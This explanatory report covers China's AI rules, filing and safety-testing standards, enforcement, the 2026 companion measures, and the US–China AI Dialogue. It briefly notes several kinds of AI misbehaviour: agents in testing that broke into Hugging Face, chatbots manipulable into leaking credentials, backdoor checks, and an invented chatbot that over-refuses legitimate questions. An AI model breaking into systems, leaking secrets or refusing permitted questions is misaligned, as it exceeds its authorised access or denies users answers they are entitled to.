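# China's AI rules and the US–China talks on AI safety

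## What are China's AI rules and the US–China AI channel, and who runs them?

China regulates AI through a series of binding measures rather than a single AI act. Most of them apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Ministries have written separate rules for each kind of service as it spread: for algorithms that rank and recommend content (in force since March 2022), for "deep synthesis", which covers AI-made or AI-altered images, voices and video (January 2023), and for generative AI such as chatbots (August 2023). In 2026 they added rules on the ethics review of AI research, on AI agents and on AI companions (programs that keep up an emotional relationship with the user). Earlier rules still apply when new ones are added. According to Latham & Watkins' client note *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a company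 with a companion app must also comply with the algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules. Much of the system relies on filing (bei'an), in which a provider registers an algorithm or AI service with the regulator, with a safety assessment where one is required.

The US–China channel is newer and much less developed than China's AI rules. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to establish an AI Dialogue, in which officials exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and an incident channel, through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers both in three sentences, as the seventh of eight items. The incident channel may not be working yet. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and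 strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not say whether it was in operation when he described the plans on 10 November.

The US government calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. Trump has pushed the term "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). American officials now use it for all AI. In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability, so readers who assume that meaning will misread the American statements.

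### The Chinese bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of AI services. It is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet affairs that Xi chairs, so it has more influence than its formal rank suggests. Its provincial offices do much of the daily work. For example, providers of companion apps send them safety assessments, which the offices review every year.

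The CAC seldom writes rules alone. It published the companion measures in April 2026 jointly with four other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms, software and electronics; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles consumer protection and competition. They also share enforcement. If a companion service causes a security incident, the cyberspace, planning, industry and police authorities may all call in the head of the company for an interview.

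The State Council, China's cabinet, is led by the premier and sits above the ministries. Its regulations outrank any ministry's rules, but it issued none of the AI rules that Latham & Watkins listed in July 2026.

The foreign and commerce ministries matter mainly for the talks. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on what the leaders have agreed. On 19 May 2026 a ministry spokesperson confirmed the plan for a government dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The Commerce Ministry takes part in the regular trade consultations with Washington, which include the AI Dialogue. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the trade talks, also heads the Chinese side of the Dialogue, according to the ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The CAC appears neither in that statement, as the newspaper summarised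 it, nor in the Foreign Ministry's list. Its officials may well be in the delegation, but on the public record the people who write China's AI rules do not lead the AI talks with the United States.

### The American bodies

The US Treasury, under Bessent, leads the talks for the American side. Rogue software and biological weapons are unusual subjects for a finance ministry, but the reason for the arrangement is largely practical. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, diplomats and science officials ran the first round of AI talks, under President Joe Biden. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the subject passed to the trade teams, who already met often and had a stable line to each other. The analysis also predicted a possible drawback, that the talks would lean towards trade-related questions such as export controls, the US rules that restrict Chinese buyers' access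 to advanced chips, whether through purchase or remote use.

The State Department and China's Foreign Ministry prepare the summits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke with Foreign Minister Wang Yi on 11 November, a week before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The White House sets the US position and publishes the American account of what the presidents agreed. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails (rules, tests and limits meant to keep AI systems from causing harm) because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

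The technical knowledge is elsewhere, in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It was set up to test advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. That makes it the nearest American counterpart to the Chinese offices that review assessments, though unlike them it cannot order a service off the market. Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" falls within CAISI's field.

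The Commerce Department also writes the export controls, and it tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the new limits, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent and Rubio, who sat on either side of Trump at the meeting with Xi, were therefore offering cooperation on AI risk in the same week that they were restricting Chinese access to AI chips.

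### What force a Chinese rule has

English names are a poor guide to the rank of a Chinese rule. The "Generative AI Regulation," as lawyers abroad call it, is formally a set of interim measures. Ministries issue these measures, which rank below both laws and State Council regulations. They still bind companies from the day they take effect, and they can stay in place for years.

| Instrument | Issuer | Force |
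|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; the widest range of penalties |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Binding; ranks below laws |
| Ministry measures or provisions, often "interim" | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding; low ceilings on fines |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding technical requirements |
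| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary on paper |
| Policy opinions and plans | State Council, Party bodies or ministries | Direct officials; carry no penalties for companies |

Chinese courts that review an official decision must apply laws and State Council regulations, but they only "refer to" ministry measures and may decline to apply one that conflicts with a higher rule. A ministry measure's lower rank also limits the fines it can set. Under the companion measures, a company that refuses to correct a serious breach faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life and health and harm results. Those two maximums match the ceilings that the State Council set in 2021 for fines in ministry rules, so they are weak evidence of how seriously the CAC takes AI companions. The same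 authorities can also order the company to stop providing the service, which will worry a large company much more. If the conduct also breaks the law on cybersecurity, data security or personal information, the penalties in that law apply.

China's laws contain little about AI specifically. The amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since January 2026, but the article mostly commits the state to supporting research and improving oversight, and leaves companies' duties to the measures below.

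Standards fill in the detail. For example, a mandatory standard has set out how providers must label AI-generated content since September 2025. In theory, companies can achieve the aims of a recommended standard by other means. In practice, regulators use recommended standards to assess services, and few companies will risk a refused filing by departing from them. Policy opinions set priorities for ministries and local governments, and often give early notice of rules to come. When a new Chinese "AI regulation" appears in the news, it is therefore useful to check first which of these it is.

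### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and malfunctions, and "security" means protection from somebody who intends harm, such as a hacker or a hostile state. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi urged the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes the state news agency Xinhua, translates the same remark as "security risks". Both versions most likely come from a single phrase, anquan fengxian. A Latham & Watkins note on one set of measures also uses both words, referring to a provider's "safety assessment" and an app store's "security management responsibilities".

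The problem goes beyond translation because the dangers the two governments have in mind only partly overlap. To most American specialists, "AI safety" suggests dangerous capabilities and systems that escape control. A Chinese official in charge of AI anquan has to consider those and also what a chatbot writes about the Communist Party. A single article of the companion measures bans content ranging from subversion of state power and "historical nihilism" (the official term for unwelcome accounts of the Party's past) to the encouragement of suicide. Two delegations can therefore agree to cooperate on "AI safety" while meaning different sets of risks.

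Washington treats chip controls as a matter of national security, separate from talks on AI safety, and can tighten the controls while pursuing the talks. That separation is harder to express in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The September agreement avoids this problem, whether or not its drafters meant it to. In both governments' published wording, the officials will discuss "risks and benefits" and the channel is for "incidents", and the sentence mentions neither safety nor security.

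### Terms for the dangers and the talks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No agreed threshold defines the category, and a model at the frontier one year is commonplace the next. The Chinese measures on AI services are instead based on what a service does and how many people use it. For example, a companion app needs a new assessment when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, regardless of how capable its model is.

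An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, taking many steps without a human instructing each one. Agents became a higher diplomatic priority in 2026 after some that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent listed the dangers he wanted the two sides to agree on, naming "uncontrollable agents" first and then non-state actors, including hackers.

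Severe risk means very large-scale harm from AI-aided biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, or loss of human control over a system. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists all three among the shared concerns, with military use and mass surveillance as possible points of conflict.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as the AI Dialogue, are between serving officials, who can commit their governments. Track 2 talks bring together scholars, former officials and companies, who can speak more freely because nothing they say is binding. Track 1.5 talks mix the two. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), one held in Beijing on 25 August 2026 had AI on its agenda, and its participants included Chinese agencies and think tanks and, on the American side, the Asia Society.

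After a Track 1 meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own account of what happened, which the other side has not necessarily approved. The two can differ a good deal. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the readouts of the May summit and found that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. They may also disagree about terminology. The White House stated in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". When asked about this, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and it continued to write "AI". This report therefore counts a promise as a shared commitment only if both governments have stated it publicly.

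### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

The second session of the AI Dialogue is listed below under its announced date, which comes from UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The last entry is the upcoming Miami summit, which Trump expects Xi to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

| Date | Rule or meeting |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Algorithm recommendation rules take effect |
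| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis rules take effect |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI interim measures take effect |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden–Xi summit, Woodside, near San Francisco |
| 14 May 2024 | First US–China government talks on AI, Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling measures for AI-generated content take effect |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect |
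| 20 March 2026 | Ministries issue the AI ethics review measures |
| 14 May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Beijing |
| 15 July 2026 | AI companion interim measures take effect |
| 20–23 September 2026 | Trade consultations, New York and Washington, with the first session of the AI Dialogue |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to the United States |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen |
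| 27 November 2026 | Announced date of the second session of the AI Dialogue |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit, Miami |

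## What must a company do in China before it offers an AI service to the public?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must test it, document the tests and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Most of these duties come from four sets of ministry rules that took effect between March 2022 and September 2025, and a national standard sets out the tests. Most of these requirements do not apply to a company that uses its model only internally.

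### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) cover software that chooses what people see online. This includes news feeds, short videos, search rankings and shopping sites, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. Platforms may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, or run algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending. They must also give prominent space on front pages and lists of popular searches to information that fits "mainstream value orientations", which in practice means the Party's.

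These provisions matter to AI companies mostly because they introduced a filing requirement. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it can influence what people think or help them to organise. The provisions do not define these terms, but the CAC and the police had already applied them in 2018 to forums, microblogs, chat groups and live streams, and they are broad enough to cover a general chatbot. The provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a report assessing its own algorithm within ten working days of launching the service. If the documents are complete, the cyberspace authorities must issue a filing number within 30 working days, so on paper the filing is a notification rather than a licence.

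The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect in January 2023. The definition of "deep synthesis" covers deepfakes, music, virtual scenes and question-and-answer dialogue, so text chatbots fell under these provisions before any rules were written for them. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish. They must review what users enter and what the system produces. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt its users to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. Companies that supply the underlying technology to other providers have to file as well.

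The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their most consequential article holds a provider responsible for what its model generates, as the producer of that content, whereas a social network hosts posts written by others. If illegal content appears, the company must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report it to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities.

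The measures also cover development. Companies must get training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and generally get consent to use personal information. Inspectors can require a company to explain where its data came from and how people labelled it. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing.

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) turned a general duty to mark AI output into a detailed one in September 2025. They require an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text beside an image or a spoken announcement in an audio clip. They also require an implicit label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and the item. The mandatory labelling standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content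 labeling*, adds the technical detail.

Social platforms must check for these labels when users upload files. If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform marks the post as AI-generated. If there is no implicit label but the uploader declares that the content is AI-made, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has neither but detects traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI-generated. However, a provider may give a user a file without the explicit label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility in the service agreement. The provider must then keep the log for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file, so investigators can still trace it unless somebody strips the metadata, which the measures forbid.

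### Which services the rules cover

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities, research institutes or cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank, for example, does not have to file anything to give its staff an assistant that drafts loan reports. If the bank puts the same assistant into its customer app, it becomes a provider with duties on data, content and complaints, and it must also file if the service can influence public opinion. The measures also do not cover a Chinese company that serves only customers abroad.

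The research exemption allows a developer to train a very capable model and test it privately for months before the interim measures apply. China's data and cybersecurity laws apply throughout, and the 2026 rules on research ethics cover some of this work.

Companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface (API) count as providers, and so do companies that build public apps on that access. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* (6 December 2026) reports that the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security, in an account of police inspections, complained that many firms still think the model's developer carries the whole responsibility. The bureau says anyone who offers the service to the public must register it and assess its safety independently.

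Foreign services are not exempt. If a service from outside the mainland breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can notify other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which usually means blocking it.

### The tests, followed through one invented chatbot

The interim measures require a security assessment but give no method. Companies find one in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. It followed *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by the national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260), known in the industry as TC260-003. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard and now take its tests. Universities, a police research institute and the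 national computer emergency team also helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are types of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property. Seven concern other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

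Suppose a firm in Hangzhou is building Lantern, a text chatbot in Chinese and English. Its engineers list websites, open datasets and a commercial archive as possible data sources. Before collecting anything from a source, they take a random sample, and if more than 5% of it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, they must exclude the source. In a sample of 2,000 posts from a discussion forum, 130 (6.5%) contain such information, so the engineers exclude the forum. They repeat the check on the data they collect from the remaining sources. They also follow websites' instructions to automated crawlers and keep the archive's contract, which includes the seller's commitments on the quality and safety of the data. For the English data, they may use foreign sources in "reasonable" combination with domestic ones, but there is no set ratio.

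A data source can pass with 4% bad material, so engineers still have to filter everything before training. The company then checks the filtered data twice. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

The firm must also train and examine its annotators, the people who write and grade the examples from which Lantern learns how to respond. Annotators may not review their own work. A reviewer must approve every safety example, but a spot check of each batch is enough for ordinary ones. During training, the firm must treat the safety of Lantern's replies as one of the main measures of quality and regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

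To test Lantern, the firm first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could provoke risky answers. Each of the 17 risks on core values and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The testers draw at least 1,000 questions and judge the replies by hand, and they run at least another 1,000 through automated checks. In each test, at least 90% of the replies must be free of all 31 risks. Lantern passes with 93% and 95%. The rate applies to the model's output before any further processing, so the firm cannot meet it by filtering replies before users see them.

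Lantern must also pass two refusal tests. It must decline at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and about gender, age and health. Lantern declines 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), but after its safety training it also declines 21 of the 300 it should answer (7%), mostly on modern Chinese history. That result alone makes it non-compliant on output safety, whatever its other scores. The firm retrains it until it declines only 12 of the questions it should answer (4%).

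| Check | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, read by staff | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Weekly updates |
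| Bank of risky questions | 2,000 questions, of which 1,000 drawn for each test | At least 90% of replies acceptable |
| Questions to decline | 500 questions, of which 300 drawn | At least 95% declined |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions, of which 300 drawn | No more than 5% declined |

These thresholds count every failure equally, which is a weakness in a safety measure. A reply that leaks a trade secret counts the same as one that encourages terrorism, and a model can fail on one risky question in ten and still pass. That is tolerable for rude remarks but a poor guide to rare, catastrophic outputs. None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

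Lantern can now apply through its local cyberspace office, and the filing is complete when the national CAC accepts it. The application includes materials on labelling. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had helped them cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The 2022 provisions let companies file after launch, but the police bureau describes the filing of AI models as an entry procedure, so a cautious firm files before launch.

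Before Lantern opens to the public, the app store asks whether the app offers generative AI and checks its labelling documents. Once Lantern opens, the firm displays the model's name and filing number in the app. Users verify their identities, and they can stop the firm from training on their conversations through a setting they can reach within four clicks, which the standard gives as an example of a convenient method. The firm updates its keyword library every week and its question banks every month, suspends users who repeatedly enter illegal content, and assesses Lantern again after each important update.

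### Filing in numbers

If a company trains or adapts its own model, it must file at the national level, as Lantern's maker did. A company that only calls a model that has already been filed instead registers its app with the local cyberspace office. These registrations are counted separately from filings.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and features registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
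| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, more of each than in all of 2025. Registrations have overtaken filings, probably because more and more businesses build on another company's model. Of the 133 services filed in September and October, three run directly on phones and one simulates human interaction, a category that the companion rules now cover. The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figures, from which the 2024 figures can be calculated by subtraction.

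These totals do not equal the number of AI models or companies in China, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) pointed out. The CAC's notice also omits the number of rejected applications, so outsiders cannot work out how hard the assessment is to pass. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026.

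### Enforcement and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Most of the visible enforcement comes in campaigns. In July 2026 the CAC published results from the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI. It had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Earlier in the year, the firm had listed a crackdown on false information that people spread without AI labels. The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and apps on the two official lists in October. Even if some were small tools or duplicates, a good deal of Chinese AI evidently reaches the public without filing.

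Police inspected services that had already completed filing and found that more than 60% of the companies had problems with the source, annotation or use of their training data. Over 200 services lacked papers under the ranked cybersecurity protection system, a general scheme that grades networks by the harm that a successful attack would cause. Some leading model developers had left the vetting and training of outsourced annotators entirely to their suppliers and did not know how the suppliers handled it, although the standard makes those checks part of the assessment. Lianhe Zaobao quoted the bureau's conclusion that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

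Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, had similar doubts. In its introductory note, the center said it was unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

The fines in the AI rules themselves are small. The 2022 algorithm provisions cap fines at 100,000 yuan, the usual ceiling for ministry rules. The 2023 measures set no fines and instead refer to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the measures let regulators issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The heavier penalties are in the Cybersecurity Law. An amendment that took effect in January raised the law's fines and extended its reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

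Article 20 of the law, which covers AI, provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, but it sets no duties for companies and no penalties. The July bulletin from Merits & Tree carried a report that the National Development and Reform Commission wanted faster work on a separate AI law, which might add them.

What AI companies have to fear is the law's general chapter on liability, since anyone who provides network services is a "network operator". The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) sets these fines for companies, in yuan:

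| Stage | Neglect of basic network security duties | Failure to stop or delete prohibited information |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–500,000 |
| Refusal to correct | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million |
| Severe consequences or circumstances | 500,000–2 million | 500,000–2 million |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | 2–10 million | 2–10 million |

Ten million yuan is about US$1.5 million. Individual managers can also face fines of up to one million yuan. In the most serious cases involving prohibited information, the authorities must also order suspension, closure or the loss of a licence. Because the 2023 measures treat a provider as the producer of its model's output, a provider whose chatbot keeps generating banned content could plausibly face the penalties in the right-hand column.

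### The censorship objection

Critics argue that much of this is political censorship under the name of safety. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) wrote that the Chinese government has gone beyond censoring media and online platforms, and that political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and run. In a more neutral analysis, the scholars Zou and Zhang also found that the interim measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content.

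The standard's numbers support the critics. The keyword library needs at least 200 terms for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for privacy, fraud or danger to health. The bank of risky questions needs at least 50 questions for each core-values risk and 20 for each privacy risk. The fines follow a similar pattern, since a first failure to remove prohibited information can cost ten times as much as a first failure to protect a network.

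The standard's refusal tests cap refusals at 5%, which prevents companies from making a chatbot decline every question about Chinese politics or history. That would be the easiest way to stay out of trouble. But replies must still avoid harming the "national image", and the standard expects them to conform to "mainstream perception". On a subject such as the events of 1989, a company could hardly meet both the refusal cap and these content requirements except by excluding the question or giving the official account.

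Defenders of the system reply first that it deals with real harms. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos that realistically imitated the voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, and drew more than 120 million views. They included vulgar insults that Lei had never uttered. The police also report that criminals use AI to mass-produce voices, photographs and identity documents for fraud. Labels, consent for voice editing and identity checks are sensible responses to these harms, whatever one thinks of the Party. American AI companies also restrict several of the eight core-values risks, such as terrorism and pornography, in their own products.

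The other reply is that the system builds testing capacity. To file a chatbot, a company needs question banks, trained reviewers and records, and must repeat the tests when the model changes. If regulators changed the list of risks, the company could use the same people and procedures to test for other dangers that appear in a chatbot's replies, such as advice on self-harm or help with a scam. They would be less useful for testing what a model can do when somebody gets round its refusals or when it acts as an agent with tools, because question banks and refusal counts do not measure ability.

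The December inspections suggest that the capacity has so far stayed close to its original purpose. The police bureau found that most operators still focus their protective resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" and have little verifiable control over where outputs and data go. Inspectors found weak passwords, and models that attackers could manipulate into revealing personal information or internal credentials. Although the bureau is part of the security apparatus and does not object to censorship, it advised companies to extend their safety work from content review to the whole system, by intercepting high-risk requests more effectively, keeping full records of data use, and making the repair of security flaws a condition of launch.

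## What do the 2026 rules on AI companions, agents and research ethics add?

Most of the rules in force before 2026 concern what an AI system produces. Three documents that Chinese ministries published in April and May 2026 instead cover how a companion app may treat people who grow attached to it, what an AI agent may do without asking its user, and which AI research needs an ethics review. Only the interim measures on companions are a full ministry rule with fines. The ethics measures require organisations that develop AI to follow a review procedure, even if they offer nothing to the public. The document on agents mainly assigns work to the ministries themselves.

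### Which services count as companions

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued draft rules for any AI product that imitates human personality, thinking and ways of communicating and that interacts emotionally with people. A general chatbot that consoles a user after a bad day could fit that description. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, described the draft as a significant expansion from content controls towards wider social harms such as addiction. It added that how burdensome the rules became would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots.

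The final measures, which the CAC and four other bodies issued on 10 April, are narrower than the draft. In the full translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they apply only to services that offer the public *sustained* emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support, by text, image, voice or video. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve sustained emotional interaction. The drafters also dropped a phrase about preventing "abuse and loss of control" from the statement of principles. They kept the user thresholds and two-hour reminders from the draft, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) summarised.

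Calling a product a work assistant is not enough to exempt it, because the exemption depends on how the product behaves. *当AI成为"陪伴者"*, a practical guide on the legal site Mondaq, gives the example of an office assistant that remembers an employee's moods over many conversations and keeps up a relationship with them. The guide suggests four signs of a companion: it has a stable character with a memory, it keeps the relationship going between sessions (for instance by writing first), it offers comfort or intimacy, and its maker earns money from the user's attachment. The guide's examples include the Chinese apps Maoxiang and Xingye and a desktop robot pet called Ropet. The measures contain no such list, and a regulator could weigh the signs differently.

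Lawyers have also read the territorial scope differently. In a January commentary on the draft, Han Kun (2026) noted that the wording could cover foreign providers serving users in mainland China. Latham & Watkins thinks the final measures probably do not cover such providers, because they do not address the point, while the 2023 generative AI measures expressly mention foreign services. The difference may matter little in practice, since the CAC can already use the 2023 measures to have a foreign chatbot blocked.

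### One app, from launch to 100,000 monthly users

Harbour is a hypothetical app made by a 25-person firm in Chengdu. Its users talk to one of 40 characters, including a retired teacher, a bookseller and a girlfriend. The firm rents a model that another company has already filed, so it registers the app locally and files its own algorithm. The companion measures also require a safety assessment. The Mondaq guide treats this as separate from those two procedures because the assessment deals with dependence and self-harm. The firm must carry it out at launch, however few users it expects, and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office.

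The report covers the firm's safety measures, its training data, how it handles users in extreme situations, and how it protects minors and older people. It also covers complaints, the repair of serious problems, and how many users the firm has, their ages and their hours of use. The rules set no pass mark for any of this, whereas the national standard for chatbots sets percentages for almost everything. So two firms could assess the same app with very different strictness.

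When users sign up, they have to state their age and name a guardian or an emergency contact. What Harbour must do after that depends on what it learns about them:

| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The user is under 18 | Offer no virtual partner, relative or other intimate relationship; switch to a minors' mode |
| The user is under 14 | Also get a parent's or guardian's consent for any other companion service |
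| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user of the time, and again after each further two hours |
| Signs of excessive dependence | Show a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from AI |
| Extreme emotions | Produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or major financial loss | Step in with help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact |
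| A request to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the conversation |

A girl of 16 registers with Harbour as a woman of 25 and chooses a boyfriend character. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily (2026) that a provider has to verify a user's age again if their behaviour suggests they are a child, even if they passed the first check. Harbour's software notices messages about homework and school timetables, and the firm asks for further proof. Once it has identified her as a minor, it removes the boyfriend character. Her parents can receive safety alerts, see an overview of her use, block characters and limit her spending. If the firm has made a mistake about her age, she needs a way to complain.

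Another user writes that he sent his savings to an investment adviser he met online, who has since vanished. This is enough to require Harbour to intervene, because the measures list major financial loss, along with suicide, as a reason to do so. The measures do not specify how quickly the firm must act or whether a staff member must take over the conversation.

By November, Harbour has 260,000 registered users, 104,000 of whom used it that month. The monthly figure alone is enough to require a new assessment, although Harbour is far short of one million registered users and its design has not changed. This time it has data on how many people talk for more than two hours at a stretch, how old they are, how often the crisis procedure started and what users complained about. The measures set no deadline for the report and do not define a monthly active user. They also do not require the office's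 approval, so Harbour keeps running while officials read the report.

The provincial office passes the report to other departments. If its yearly review finds that Harbour has not assessed the app properly, the office can order a new assessment or inspect the firm. App stores must also check the assessment and filing papers, and remove or suspend an app that breaks the rules. A substantial change to the service, such as letting the girlfriend speak in a cloned voice, would require another assessment.

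The ban on intimate characters for minors rests on alarming cases and fairly thin survey evidence. China National Radio's website reported in June 2025 that a character in an AI chat app kept sending sexual messages to a girl who had told it she was ten, and that the app led her to cut her wrist. In a survey of about 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, cited by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people. We can't tell from this whether chatbots drew children away from other people or lonely children turned to chatbots. There has been similar pressure in the United States. After lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

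### Closures before and after 15 July

Officials and companies began to act before the measures took effect. In April and May, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) tested several companion apps and found that a single tap skipped the "youth mode", that characters made sexual advances and that users could pay to unlock intimate scenes. Hangzhou's Yuhang district cyberspace office then had one of the apps, EchoMe, removed from app stores so that it could be changed. Another companion app, MoMood, suspended its whole service from 21 May. Zhumengdao, a Shanghai app, began to require real-name verification from users who said they were 18 or older.

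After 15 July the reporters returned to the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji. It had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July the CAC announced a campaign against problems in AI software, including vulgar characters. The newspaper described no fines under the new measures, and the removal of EchoMe followed the reporters' tests, not a safety assessment.

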